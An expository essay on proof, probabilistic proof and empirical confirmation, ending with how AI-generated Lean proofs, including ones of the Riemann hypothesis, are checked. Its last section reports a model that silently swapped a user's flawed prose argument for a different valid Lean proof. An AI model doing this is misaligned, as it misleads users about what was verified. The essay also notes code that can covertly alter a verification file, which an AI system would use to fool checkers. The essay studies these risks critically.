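Checking a multiplication is itself reasoning, and people make mistakes in reasoning. David Hume drew a skeptical conclusion from this in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739, section 1.4.1). He accepted that the rules of the demonstrative sciences are certain. But people sometimes misapply them, he argued, so their confidence in a result should depend on how often they make mistakes, which they know only from experience. In Hume's words, "all knowledge degenerates into probability." He observed that mathematicians become more confident in a new proof each time they go over it, and even more so when their friends approve of it.

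Suppose a careful mathematician makes a mistake in one step out of 10,000, and mistakes are independent. A proof of n steps then has a 0.9999^n chance of containing no mistake. This is about 90% for 1,000 steps and 37% for 10,000. For 100,000 steps it is about one in 22,000, so a proof that long almost certainly contains a mistake.

Hume's argument doesn't make validity a matter of degree. If every step of a proof is valid, the conclusion follows from the premises with certainty, however long the proof is. But it is only probable that every step on the page is valid. The certainty may therefore seem of little help to someone deciding whether to believe the theorem, who has only the page to go on.

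A better reply is that mathematicians recheck proofs. Suppose each new reader independently catches 90% of the mistakes that remain. The 100,000-step proof starts with ten mistakes on average, but after three readers the chance that none are left is about 99%. This calculation is weakest in assuming independence, because readers may well miss the same mistakes the author missed. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-color theorem, which concerns the coloring of maps, was accepted for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the flaw.

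Mathematicians can also repair many of the mistakes they find. Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993, a reader then found a serious gap, and Wiles closed it by the autumn of 1994 with help from Richard Taylor. If only one mistake in a hundred is beyond repair, the 100,000-step proof has about a 90% chance of containing no fatal mistake, even before anyone rechecks it. For someone who wants to know whether the theorem is true, this figure matters more than the chance that the proof is flawless. Mathematicians also usually use a long proof's intermediate results elsewhere and test them on examples, which tends to expose false ones.

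Hume went further and argued that a person's estimate of her own reliability is fallible, as is her assessment of that estimate, and that each new doubt lowers the probability until none is left. This part of the argument is much weaker, because an estimate can be too low as well as too high. Someone who thinks her reliability is equally likely to be 85% or 95% should be 90% confident in her answer, just as she should be if she knew her reliability was 90%. Hume thought that nobody could follow the argument to its end, because people by nature cannot stop forming beliefs.

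### Probabilistic proofs

If ordinary proofs are only probably free of error, it is less obvious why mathematicians should prefer them to a random test with a tiny chance of error. In the Miller–Rabin primality test, for example, a composite number passes k independent random rounds with probability at most 4^−k.

This is the probability that a composite number passes, which differs from the probability that a number that passes is composite. About one in 150 odd numbers with 130 digits is prime. If someone picks such a number at random and it passes five rounds, the odds that it is prime rise from 1:149 to about 7:1, a probability of only about 87%, because a prime is at least 4^5 = 1,024 times as likely to pass as a composite. After twenty rounds, the odds are better than seven billion to one.

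In *The Epistemic Status of Probabilistic Proof* (1997), Fallis argued that mathematicians have no good epistemic reason to reject all probabilistic evidence. They accept proofs that leave out steps, proofs too long for most of them to read, and proofs that rely on computers. All of these can contain errors, and the chance of an error is often far more than one in a trillion. Mathematicians also cannot object that a random test fails to explain why a number is prime, since they accept many proofs that explain very little.

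The comparison makes the random test look slightly more reliable than it is. Twenty rounds on a 130-digit number involve thousands of long multiplications, and a bug in the program is much more likely than a one-in-a-trillion run of bad luck. But a program that carries out an ordinary proof can have bugs too, so Fallis's main point still holds.

Kenny Easwaran, in *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability* (2009), calls a proof transferable if a relevant expert can become convinced of its conclusion just by considering its steps. Ordinary proofs are transferable, even long ones that few people read. Probabilistic proofs lack this property because they depend on random choices that a reader cannot verify. In a probabilistic proof that a number is prime, for example, a reader can check that the number passes the test for each listed base, but not that the author picked the bases at random.

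The number 221 is composite (13 × 17), but it passes the primality test for six of the 220 bases from 1 to 220: 1, 21, 47, 174, 200 and 220. A tester who picks one base at random therefore has less than a 3% chance of getting a pass. However, a dishonest author who knows the six could publish a "proof" that 221 is prime using the bases 21, 47, 174 and 200, and every calculation in it would be correct. An honest author who happened to draw those four bases could publish exactly the same text, so the reader has to know something about the author to judge how far to trust the proof.

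Easwaran's reply seems right about the difference between the two kinds of proof, but it doesn't show that the tester herself has weak evidence. She knows how she picked her bases, and can be as confident as the numbers warrant. Transferability matters to mathematicians as a group because it lets each of them check a result without taking anyone's word for it.

A skeptical reader can also reduce the problem by running the test again with her own random bases, although she is then relying on her own evidence and not the published text. Or an author could announce the number first and take the bases from a later public lottery draw, so that readers would have to trust the record of the draw but not the author. Fallis returned to the question in *Probabilistic Proofs and the Collective Epistemic Goals of Mathematicians* (2011). He agreed that the goals of mathematicians as a group matter, but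 denied that transferability explains why they reject probabilistic proofs completely. Transferability does seem a better reason to prefer ordinary proofs than to refuse to accept any other kind.

For some primes, the calculation in a single round of the random test is a transferable proof. One example is 65,537, the largest of the five known Fermat primes. The tester starts with 3 and squares it fifteen times, keeping the remainder on division by 65,537 each time, and ends with 65,536. This passes the round, but a composite number could also pass, with a probability of up to a quarter. Because 65,536 is 2^16, however, the result also implies that the powers of 3 leave 65,536 different remainders, none of which shares a factor with 65,537. Those are all the possible remainders except 0, so no smaller number above 1 divides 65,537, which is therefore prime. A reader who follows this reasoning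 can check the result by repeating the fifteen squarings, without knowing why the author chose 3.

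## Empirical confirmation and how it differs from proof

Researchers can't prove by calculation that a drug lowers blood pressure. They have to give it to patients and measure what happens. The patients might improve even if the drug were useless, but their improvement can still support the claim that it works. By Bayes' rule, evidence E multiplies the odds of a hypothesis H by the likelihood ratio, P(E|H) / P(E|not H), just as a referee's approval multiplies the odds that a proof is valid. E confirms H when this ratio is above 1 and counts against H when it is below 1. Confirmation in this sense comes in degrees, and even strong confirmation can leave a hypothesis improbable.

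Suppose a hypothesis has a probability of 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, and is tested with the same error rates as the drug company's trials. True hypotheses pass the test 80% of the time (its power), and false ones pass 5% of the time (its false-positive rate). A pass therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.80/0.05, or 16, which raises the odds to 16 to 9, a probability of about 64%. A second independent pass raises the odds to 256 to 9, or about 97%. If the hypothesis fails the second test instead, the likelihood ratio is 0.20/0.95, and the probability drops to about 27%.

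Someone who initially gave the hypothesis a 1% chance of being true would reach 72% after it passed two tests and 98% after three. People who start with very different estimates therefore tend to end up with similar ones, provided they agree on how probable the evidence is under each hypothesis. Nobody reaches 100%, because a false hypothesis could have passed every test.

The 97% figure depends heavily on the trials being independent. The 5% false-positive rate might include a 2% chance that the researchers' blood-pressure monitors have a fault that makes any drug look effective. If both trials use those monitors, two passes raise the probability that the drug works to only about 77%. Using different monitors in the second trial would recover most of the difference.

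### Severe tests

In this example, passing the test is good evidence for a hypothesis because false hypotheses seldom pass. The philosopher Mayo (2024) bases her account of evidence on this idea. She holds that data support a claim only to the extent that the claim has passed a severe test, one that would probably have exposed a flaw in the claim if there were one.

Mayo (2025) links the current "statistical crisis" in science to flexible methods, which make it easy to find impressive effects that aren't real. For instance, a researcher may check the data at five evenly spaced points and stop as soon as the result would be significant at the 5% level. A useless drug then has about a 14% chance of passing. If the power is still 80%, the likelihood ratio of a pass falls from 16 to less than 6.

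Many Bayesians deny that the stopping plan matters to someone who has the complete data. The plan doesn't change how probable each patient's result is if the drug works, or if it doesn't, so it cancels out of the likelihood ratio. Mayo thinks that ignoring the plan is a serious defect in their approach. Both sides can agree that the plan matters to a reader who learns only that the drug passed, which is often all that readers learn.

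Severity also depends on the exact claim. Suppose a trial finds an average fall of 2 units in blood pressure, with a standard error (the typical size of the chance error in that average) of 1 unit. The severity of the claim "the true average fall is more than m" is the probability that the trial would have shown a fall smaller than 2 if the true average were m. This is about 98% for m = 0, 84% for m = 1 and 16% for m = 3. The trial is therefore good evidence that the drug lowers blood pressure, but poor evidence that it lowers it by more than 3 units on average.

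*Power, Severity, and Asymptotic Behavior* analyzes a drawback of using a fixed pass mark for severity. If the true average is exactly m, the false claim that it is more than m will reach a severity of 95% in one trial out of twenty, however large the trials are. To converge on the truth, researchers have to raise the pass mark toward 100% as their samples grow.

Mayo (2019), in *Severe Testing*, distinguishes well-tested claims from probable ones. If the drug hypothesis has a probability of 10% and an unrelated claim about the moon has a probability of 50%, the probability that both are true is 5%. If the drug passes its trial, that figure rises to 32%. On the Bayesian account, the trial has confirmed the combined claim, although nobody has tested the part about the moon. A Bayesian can reply that the arithmetic is correct, because the moon claim by itself is still at 50%. That seems right,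 but Mayo's account better matches what scientists mean when they say they have tested something.

### Prediction and accommodation

For any ten points on a graph, no two directly above each other, some polynomial of degree nine or less passes through them all. Its perfect fit is no evidence that an eleventh point will lie on the curve, because some such polynomial would have fitted the ten points wherever they were.

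Predictivism is the view that evidence confirms a theory more strongly when the theory predicted it than when the theory accommodated it. In the older usage described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), a theory predicts a result if nobody had verified that result when the theory was constructed, and accommodates it if somebody had. Maher's *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery* (1988) lists Leibniz, Huygens, Peirce and Popper among predictivism's supporters.

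In 1885 the Swiss schoolteacher Johann Balmer found a formula for the wavelengths of four lines in the spectrum of hydrogen:

λ = 364.56 × n² / (n² − 4) nanometers, for n = 3, 4, 5 and 6.

For n = 7 the formula gives 397.0, a line Balmer didn't know about. A colleague then told him that astronomers had already measured it and several more that also fitted closely. The philosopher Carl Hempel later asked whether the new lines would have confirmed the formula as strongly if Balmer had used them to find it. The fifth line tested the formula just as well as a line discovered the following year would have, because Balmer hadn't used it, although the older definition counts it as an accommodation. So the date of an observation seems to matter less than whether the theorist used it.

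Using the same data to form a hypothesis and to support it isn't always a problem. Mayo (2008) argues that the rule against using data twice exists because hypotheses need to be severely tested. Someone who measures a desk and concludes that it is 120 centimeters long has taken the hypothesis straight from the data. The conclusion is still well supported, since a good tape measure would have given a different reading if the desk were a different length.

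Maher defends predictivism with an example about coins. One person watches 99 tosses, writes down the results and adds a guess for the hundredth. Another writes down all hundred in advance and gets the first 99 right. Both lists fit the first 99 tosses, and they could be identical. But only the second person's prediction for the last toss deserves much confidence. Her chance of getting the first 99 right by luck is one in 2^99, so she must have some way of predicting the coin.

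In Maher's example, then, successful prediction is evidence about the source, and good direct evidence for the hypothesis can make it irrelevant. A physicist who can derive Balmer's formula from quantum mechanics has little reason to care which spectral lines Balmer had seen when he proposed it.

### Duhem's point

A failed prediction doesn't always refute the hypothesis behind it. The French physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out that scientists need auxiliary assumptions, such as that the instruments work and the samples are pure, to derive a prediction from a hypothesis. If the prediction fails, either the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions must be false, but the failure alone doesn't show which.

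РБК-Україна's *ШІ наближає "інопланетну науку"*, a Ukrainian news report, says that in October 2026 the company Molecule.one combined Google's model Gemini 4 Argon with its own chemistry platform, Maria, to look for a new reaction. The reaction had to remove a nitrogen atom from a molecule and join two parts of the molecule by a carbon–carbon bond. The system proposed one within three days. It later planned 384 experiments in half an hour, and chemists corrected the plan. The first experiments disappointed the chemists because two of the starting substances were incompatible in most of the runs, which neither they nor the AI had noticed. After the team replaced one substance and changed the conditions, 37 of 96 attempts gave the product.

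How much the first failures should have worried them depends on how sure they were that the substances were compatible. Suppose they had given the reaction a 50% chance of being possible and the substances a 90% chance of being compatible, and that the experiments would succeed if both were true and fail otherwise. Failure would then lower the reaction's chance to about 9%. If they had given compatibility only a 50% chance, failure would lower the reaction's chance only to 33%. Once they discovered the incompatibility, they should have gone back to 50%, because the experiments would have failed whether or not the reaction was possible.

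Scientists can abuse Duhem's point by blaming an assumption whenever a favorite theory fails. The chemists did better because they changed the substance they blamed and ran the experiments again.

### The problem of induction

Tests cover only cases that people have already observed. Henderson illustrates this in *The Problem of Induction* with the example of bread. Bread of a certain appearance has nourished people so far, which seems to justify expecting the next similar piece to do the same. Hume asked what justifies this inductive inference. A deductive argument can't, because we can suppose without contradiction that the next piece will fail to nourish. An argument from experience would be circular, because it would assume that unobserved cases resemble observed ones, which is what it needs to show.

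Bayes' rule doesn't remove the problem. Everything people have observed so far is equally probable under "bread nourishes" and "bread nourishes only until the end of this year", so the likelihood ratio between them is 1. Anyone who thinks the first is more probable must have given it a higher prior probability.

These starting assumptions can matter a great deal. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed treating every possible value of an unknown proportion, such as the proportion of swans that are white, as equally likely beforehand. Someone who does this and then sees n swans, all white, should give the next one a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) of being white. After 1,000 swans this is 99.9%. But the probability that all N swans in the population are white is (n + 1)/(N + 1), which for a million swans is only about 0.1%. A biologist who thinks that the adults of a bird species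 usually share one color would be far more confident, after the same sightings, that all the swans are white.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* describes Reichenbach's practical defense of induction. If some oracle kept making correct predictions, people who reason inductively would eventually notice and start to follow it. So if any method of prediction works in the long run, induction will too, and people lose nothing by using it. This is a fair reason to use induction, but it doesn't make the next piece of bread any more likely to nourish us. Hume's problem remains open, but it gives no reason to prefer human conclusions to those of machines, since both depend on induction.

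### Trillions of cases without a proof

Mathematicians sometimes have far more confirming cases than any biologist and still don't consider a claim established. One example is the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the Riemann zeta function, a function closely connected with the prime numbers. It states that all the function's zeros (the points where it equals zero), apart from a well-understood set, lie on a single vertical line. Platt and Trudgian (2020), in *The Riemann hypothesis is true up to 3·10^12*, confirmed this for the lowest 12,363,153,437,138 zeros outside that set, up to a height of about three trillion.

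The program calculated a related function along the line and counted how often its sign changed, since each change reveals a zero on the line. A method that goes back to Alan Turing confirmed that this count included every zero up to that height, so none lay off the line. The work took 7.5 million hours of processor-core time.

Platt and Trudgian also kept strict bounds on rounding errors. A 2004 calculation had reached nearly as high, but it was unclear how such errors had been controlled. Mathematicians wanted rigor even for a finite range, and Helfgott noted in *The ternary Goldbach problem* (2015) that they did not agree on how far anyone had fully verified the hypothesis.

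For that range, the calculation amounts to a proof. Johnston (2021), in *Improving bounds on prime counting functions*, used it to prove a precise estimate of the number of primes up to x, for every x from 2,657 to about 1.1 × 10^26. But he described a complete proof of the hypothesis as out of reach, and mathematicians regarded the hypothesis as unproved until the proof of November 2026.

Mathematicians had good reasons for requiring proof even when many cases confirmed a conjecture. In 1919 George Pólya conjectured that, for every x from 2 up, at least half of the whole numbers from 1 to x have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats. For x = 10, five of the ten numbers qualify, namely 2, 3, 5, 7 and 8 (8 is 2 × 2 × 2). The conjecture holds for more than 900 million values of x before first failing at x = 906,150,257.

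A second example comes from counting primes. Let π(x) be the number of primes up to x, and li(x) the logarithmic integral, a standard estimate of π(x). For x = 1,000,000, π(x) is 78,498 and li(x) is about 78,628. Platt and Trudgian report that Jan Büthe showed π(x) to be smaller than li(x) for every x from 2 to 10^19. But J. E. Littlewood had proved in 1914 that the difference between them changes sign infinitely often, so π(x) must sometimes be larger. Nobody has found a specific x where this happens, though mathematicians know that the first one is below about 1.4 × 10^316.

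The swings that Littlewood found depend on a factor of log log log x, which grows so slowly that it is still only about 1.3 when x is 10^19. Every case within reach was therefore bound to agree with the claim that π(x) is always smaller, even though the claim is false. They were not a severe test, and checking a trillion more nearby cases would hardly have made them one.

Proof and confirmation differ in several ways:

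| | Proof | Confirmation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Certainty | The conclusion must be true if the premises are | The conclusion is at best highly probable |
| New evidence | Cannot make a valid step invalid, though it may reveal a mistake | Can lower the probability at any time |
| Background assumptions | Axioms and earlier theorems, which the author can list | Instruments, samples, starting probabilities and the uniformity of nature, many of them unstated |
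| Transfer to others | A competent reader can check the steps | A reader must trust the report or repeat the observations |

The last contrast is less sharp in practice. Platt and Trudgian's computation took 7.5 million core hours, which few readers could repeat, so most people who use the result trust their report, much as a doctor trusts the report of a trial.

### A machine's hypotheses in the laboratory

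*Hakken* (Besold, Akujuobi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Sony AI system that proposes scientific hypotheses. The system, whose name is Japanese for "discovery", starts with a network of about 7.1 million relations that biomedical papers report between things such as genes, drugs and diseases. It combines this network with a language model that processes sentences from the papers, and predicts relations that nobody has yet reported. Each prediction comes with a confidence score and a few chains of known facts that may help explain it.

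The team first tested Hakken's prediction model by training it on relations published up to 2020 and having it predict later ones. But the language model came out in 2024, so the team could not fully rule out that it had already been trained on some of those later relations. If it had, some of its apparent predictions were accommodations of known results.

The team also used Hakken to generate new hypotheses about aging. The business magazine Inc. Russia reports that the researchers picked 1,386 items connected with aging, which form 959,805 pairs, and that Hakken produced more than 1.5 million hypotheses above its confidence threshold. Further filtering left 2,804, from which biologists chose three with scores above 0.8. In each experiment, the researchers treated cells with a compound that changes the activity of one item in the pair. They then measured the other item's protein and its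 messenger RNA, which carries the gene's instructions for making that protein.

- The first hypothesis linked the genes TP53 and BAMBI. Nutlin-3, a compound that raises the level of the protein TP53 encodes, increased BAMBI's messenger RNA by 16% after 24 hours and 38% after 48 hours.
- The second linked the enzyme RAF1 to the gene TNF. Inhibiting RAF1 moderately raised TNF's messenger RNA after 24 hours, and did so again in a repeat experiment. The cells released too little TNF protein to quantify.
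- The third linked SOAT1 and STAT3. Changing SOAT1's activity made no significant difference to STAT3's messenger RNA or protein.

Besold and colleagues count the first two hypotheses as confirmed. Duhem's point applies to all three. Nutlin-3 might affect BAMBI without involving TP53, and SOAT1 might affect STAT3 in cell types the team didn't use. The severity of the first test also depends on how many genes respond to Nutlin-3. TP53's protein regulates many genes, and the more of them respond, the less surprising it is that BAMBI did.

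A reader's opinion of Hakken affects only her initial confidence, as with the expert's proof and the crank's. Suppose the experiments had the same error rates as the drug test above. After a positive result, a biologist who took the score of 0.8 at face value would go from 80% confidence to about 98%, and one who ignored the score and started at 10% would go to 64%.

The experiments are much weaker evidence about Hakken itself. If 80% of its hypotheses with such scores are true, and the experiments are free of errors, the chance of exactly two successes in three is 38%. If half are true, the chance is also about 38%, and if 5% are true, it is 0.7%. So the result is strong evidence that such hypotheses are not nearly always false, but it can't distinguish a system that is right 80% of the time from one that is right half the time. Twelve successes in fifteen would favor the 80% rate over the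 50% rate by 18 to 1.

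## Computer-checked proofs and what they leave to trust

Mathematicians who let a computer carry out part of a proof are relying on an instrument, as biologists do. Philosophers have argued since the 1970s about whether this makes the theorem an empirical claim. The argument began with the four-color theorem, which states that four colors are enough to color any map so that no two neighboring regions share a color.

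Appel and Haken proved the theorem in 1976, 124 years after Francis Guthrie raised the question. They supposed that some maps need five colors, and considered one with as few regions as possible. They listed well over a thousand arrangements of regions, at least one of which must appear in that map. They then showed that if a map containing one of these arrangements needed five colors, some smaller map would too. This contradicts the choice of the smallest map, so no map needs five colors. Kempe's failed proof of 1879 followed the same plan with a much shorter list. Appel and Haken's list was too long to check by hand, and a computer spent more than a thousand hours checking the arrangements. They recall that this dismayed many mathematicians who had not followed the work.

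### Does using a computer make a theorem empirical?

The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko thought it did, and said so in a 1979 essay, *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance*. His argument runs roughly like this:

1. Mathematicians know that the four-color theorem is true.
2. They know it only through Appel and Haken's proof, and nobody has surveyed the part that the computer carried out.
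3. Their justification for that part therefore includes the claim that the computer and its program worked correctly.
4. That claim is empirical.
5. If someone's justification for a theorem includes an empirical claim, she knows the theorem only empirically.
6. So mathematicians know the four-color theorem only empirically.

Tymoczko compared the computer's work to an experiment that fills a gap in a traditional proof. He concluded that anyone who accepts the theorem has changed what "proof" means.

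Paul Teller replied in 1980 that Tymoczko had confused what a proof is with how people check one. Mathematicians want proofs they can survey so that they can find mistakes, but an argument too long to survey can still be a proof. This seems right, and it answers the claim about the meaning of "proof", but not the numbered argument, which concerns how people know the theorem.

Also in 1980, Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker accepted that the justification is partly empirical but denied that this was new, since people who calculate on paper depend on their own reliability, as Hume had pointed out. If premise 5 is true, much of ordinary mathematics is empirical too.

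The proof's later history supports their comparison, because an error was found in the part that people had checked by hand. According to experimentalmath.info, Ulrich Schmidt at RWTH Aachen found the error within a few years, and Appel and Haken published a corrected version in 1989.

Secco and Pereira (2017) examine how the debate drew on Ludwig Wittgenstein's distinction between proofs and experiments. An unexpected experimental result may teach scientists something about the world, but if a computer repeats a calculation and gives a different answer, people conclude that it malfunctioned, not that the arithmetic has changed. A calculation is therefore not a test of arithmetic. Tymoczko could accept this, because somebody still has to find out whether the machine malfunctioned.

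### Burge's reply

Tyler Burge attacked premise 3 in *Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds* (1998). His argument depends on a distinction between two kinds of warrant for a belief. *Cognition through Understanding*, Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of his essays, describes the distinction. People have a justification, in Burge's narrow sense, when they can give good reasons for a belief. They have an entitlement when it is reasonable for them to hold the belief even though they can't give such reasons. For example, a child can be entitled to believe what she sees without having a view on whether her eyes are reliable.

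Someone who works through a long proof relies on her memory of the earlier lines. Burge held that memory preserves those results without adding a premise to the proof. If "my memory is reliable" had to be a premise, no proof longer than a few lines could give anyone a priori knowledge. He treated eyesight similarly. A reader needs it to find out what a page says, but it is not her evidence for the theorem.

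The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Tyler Burge* describes how Burge extended his account of testimony to computer proofs. Burge held that people are entitled to accept what an apparently rational source presents as true, unless they have reason to doubt it. People design computers to carry out reasoning, so a mathematician can be entitled to accept a computer's result in the same way. On this view, a reader needs no evidence that the machine works, though evidence that it doesn't would remove that entitlement.

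The argument is weakest where it moves from people to machines. A program that printed "proved" for every input would look rational to someone who saw only one of its answers. Burge could reply that learning more about the program would remove the entitlement to trust it. But it is hard to see why someone who knows nothing about a program should start by trusting it, unless experience has taught her what programs are usually like.

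*Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* defends a narrower version of Burge's view. It argues that Appel and Haken gained a priori knowledge because their program automated steps that a human mathematician could have taken. Modern language models do not work like this, so their answers alone do not give a priori knowledge in the same way. Those answers can give it when combined with a proof checker that automates human reasoning.

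The dispute makes little difference to how confident a mathematician should be. Suppose she knows that one in a million computer runs of a certain kind contains an undetected error. Tymoczko would count this as uncertainty in one of her premises, and Burge as a possible defeater. Either way, she can't reasonably be more than 99.9999% confident based on a single run.

### How Lean checks a proof

Appel and Haken wrote their program specifically to prove the four-color theorem, and anyone who relied on their result had to trust that program. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a proof of the theorem, including the computation, in the proof assistant Coq. Coq's kernel, the small program that accepts or rejects each proof, is the same for every theorem, so a reader has to trust one general program that many people have examined and used.

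Lean, the proof assistant that AI companies mostly use, works on the same principle. It treats a statement as a type, a description that an object may fit, and a proof of the statement as an object that fits it. A proof of "if P then Q" is a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q. If h is such a function and p is a proof of P, applying h to p gives a proof of Q. The kernel only has to confirm that h takes proofs of P and that p is one. If someone supplies a proof of R instead, the kernel rejects it. The kernel checks each step of a longer proof by fixed rules of this kind.

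People seldom write out these steps. They write short commands, such as one to simplify an equation, and other parts of Lean find the steps. An AI model can also write the commands. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) point out that the search can be arbitrarily complex and unreliable, because the kernel checks the result. If the kernel works and has accepted a proof, who wrote the proof has no further bearing on whether to believe it, as with Lu's factor of RSA-260.

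Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* makes a related point about computers checking each other's work. An AI model is statistical and can produce a plausible but invalid step. The kernel that checks its proofs is a conventional program that follows exact rules, so it isn't swayed by fluent writing the way a human referee might be.

Every proof also needs axioms, which Lean accepts without proof. Three are standard:

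- Propositional extensionality (`propext`) treats two statements as equal if each implies the other.
- Quotient soundness (`Quot.sound`) allows mathematicians to treat related objects as equal, as when 1/2 and 2/4 become the same fraction.
- Choice (`Classical.choice`) picks an object from any type that has at least one.

An author using Lean can add other axioms, even the theorem itself. An author can also leave a gap in a proof with the keyword `sorry`, which lets the file compile with a warning. Lean has a command that lists every axiom a theorem depends on, which reveals both.

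### Buzzard's questions

By autumn 2026, AI companies were publishing far more Lean code than anyone could read. On his blog Xena, in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard set out four questions that people should ask before they accept that AI-written code has established a theorem. In brief:

1. Does the statement in Lean match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
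3. Does the code prove that statement?
4. Is the proof valid?

Buzzard illustrates the first question with a Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem. It states that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then a^n + b^n is not equal to c^n. This looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and if a, b and c are all 0 and n is 3, both sides are 0. Lean still compiles the statement because it is meaningful.

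Nobody could prove this statement, so people would notice the mistake. But suppose the author tried to exclude zero and typed a < 0 instead of a > 0. No natural number is less than 0, so the statement would make no claim about any actual number, and Lean would accept a very short proof of it. A proof is therefore good evidence against mistakes that make a statement false, but no evidence against mistakes that make it too weak.

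Both points matter for theorems with long definitions. The company Axiom has formalized the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. About 5,600 lines of definitions determine what its Lean statement means, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked them carefully. He thinks the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. That is reasonable, since an incorrect definition of one of the groups would probably have made the list wrong and the theorem false. But a successful proof would not reveal a definition that made the theorem easier to prove than it should be.

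A paper can come with valid Lean code that does not prove its main theorem. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and Buzzard counts 290 results with accompanying Lean code. For around 38 of these, or 13%, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI had not claimed that the code proved more.

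The second question can be hard to answer for practical reasons. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own computer ran out of memory. He refused to say anything about the result until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. The code compiled on that machine.

The third and fourth questions are there because code that compiles can still mislead. For example, a file can redefine a familiar symbol so that a statement looks like the intended one but means something else. A tool called Comparator guards against this. The user writes a separate "challenge" file containing the statement without a proof, and Comparator confirms that the submitted code proves exactly that statement, uses only permitted axioms and passes the kernel. Its documentation, published by Lean, lists what the user must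 still assume, including that at least one kernel is correct. The user must also not have compiled the suspicious code beforehand, because compiling can run hidden commands that might have altered the challenge file.

### Checking the Riemann hypothesis

On November 20, 2026, Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. He released only Lean code, without a conventional paper. Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) gives the code's length as 17,374,215 lines. Reading one line every ten seconds for eight hours a day would take more than sixteen years.

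The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), and explained how it met each of Buzzard's four criteria. Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics. It already contained a statement of the hypothesis, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted before anybody had a proof. It says that for every complex number s, if

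- ζ(s) = 0, where ζ is the Riemann zeta function,
- s is not −2(n + 1) for any natural number n, and
- s is not 1,

then the real part of s is 1/2.

The second condition excludes the well-understood zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. It uses n + 1 because n can be 0. Forgetting the 1 would have done no harm here, unlike in the Fermat example, because it would only have excluded s = 0 as well, which is not a zero of the function since ζ(0) is −1/2. The third condition excludes s = 1, where the zeta function has no value but Lean requires it to have one.

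*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) contains the most detailed published log of the checks. All 175,187 files in the proof compiled without errors. The five main theorems, which include a generalized hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. Sutherland also confirmed that his copy of Mathlib, the library that defines the zeta function, was identical to the official one, byte for byte. Otherwise someone could have changed that definition without changing the text of the theorem.

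He then replayed the modules one at a time in Lean's own kernel, which accepted them all. He also exported the complete proof to a single file of about 62 gigabytes, which contains no commands that could run. Two independently written kernels accepted this file, nanoda in about 28 minutes and con-leche in just over three. Another checker, lean4lean, at first stopped on five modules because they exceeded its step limit, but it accepted them once Sutherland raised the limit.

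According to the Russian technology site iXBT, Lean's official kernel was still checking the exported file when the log was updated on November 22, and the full Comparator run had not finished. In their November 21 statement, the communities had already listed the official kernel among the checkers that had accepted the export, so another group may have completed the kernel check first.

A shorter proof soon made this discrepancy unimportant. On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a proof of the same five theorems in about 76,000 lines, again produced with Claude. ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* explains that they expanded the definitions into one long, flat argument, looked for simplifications across the old module boundaries, and then repackaged it. Some parts needed entirely new arguments. The original took 21 hours to compile on a powerful machine, while the shorter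 version takes one or two hours on an ordinary one.

Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that he had already compiled the long version himself and run it through two kernels. By November 26 he had also checked the short version's 794 modules. Comparator confirmed that the five theorems match the challenge file, and all six kernels, including the official one, accepted the proof. Rubinstein notes that Sutherland's runs gave the same result. At one line every ten seconds, a person could read the short version in less than a month, though understanding it would take much longer. According to ITHome, its authors say no mathematician has yet read all of it.

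The list of axioms a proof uses can matter as much as whether the kernel accepts it. On November 29 the company Axiom announced an extension of the result to some of the zeta functions attached to other number systems. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* reports that the code compiles but uses three extra axioms, which stand for theorems from the literature. Somebody still has to confirm that those axioms match the published theorems exactly. Alpöge's proof needs no such check.

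### When the prose and the Lean code differ

Formal checks establish the theorem in the Lean file. Many AI-generated results also come with a proof in ordinary mathematical prose. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows why the Lean code doesn't guarantee that the prose proof is correct, although readers may assume it does.

In their simplest example, they gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a flawed proof that p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The theorem is true, but the proof wrongly factored p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which gives −1 at x = 0, while p(0) is 1. When they asked the model to write this argument in Lean, it found the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a valid proof. A user who checked only that the code compiled would conclude that her argument was correct, although the model had replaced it.

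They describe a loop in which the model uses the prose proof as a guide, writes a Lean proof, tests it and revises it until Lean accepts it. Nothing in the loop tests whether the Lean proof follows the prose proof. If the prose proof is wrong, the model can succeed only by departing from it.

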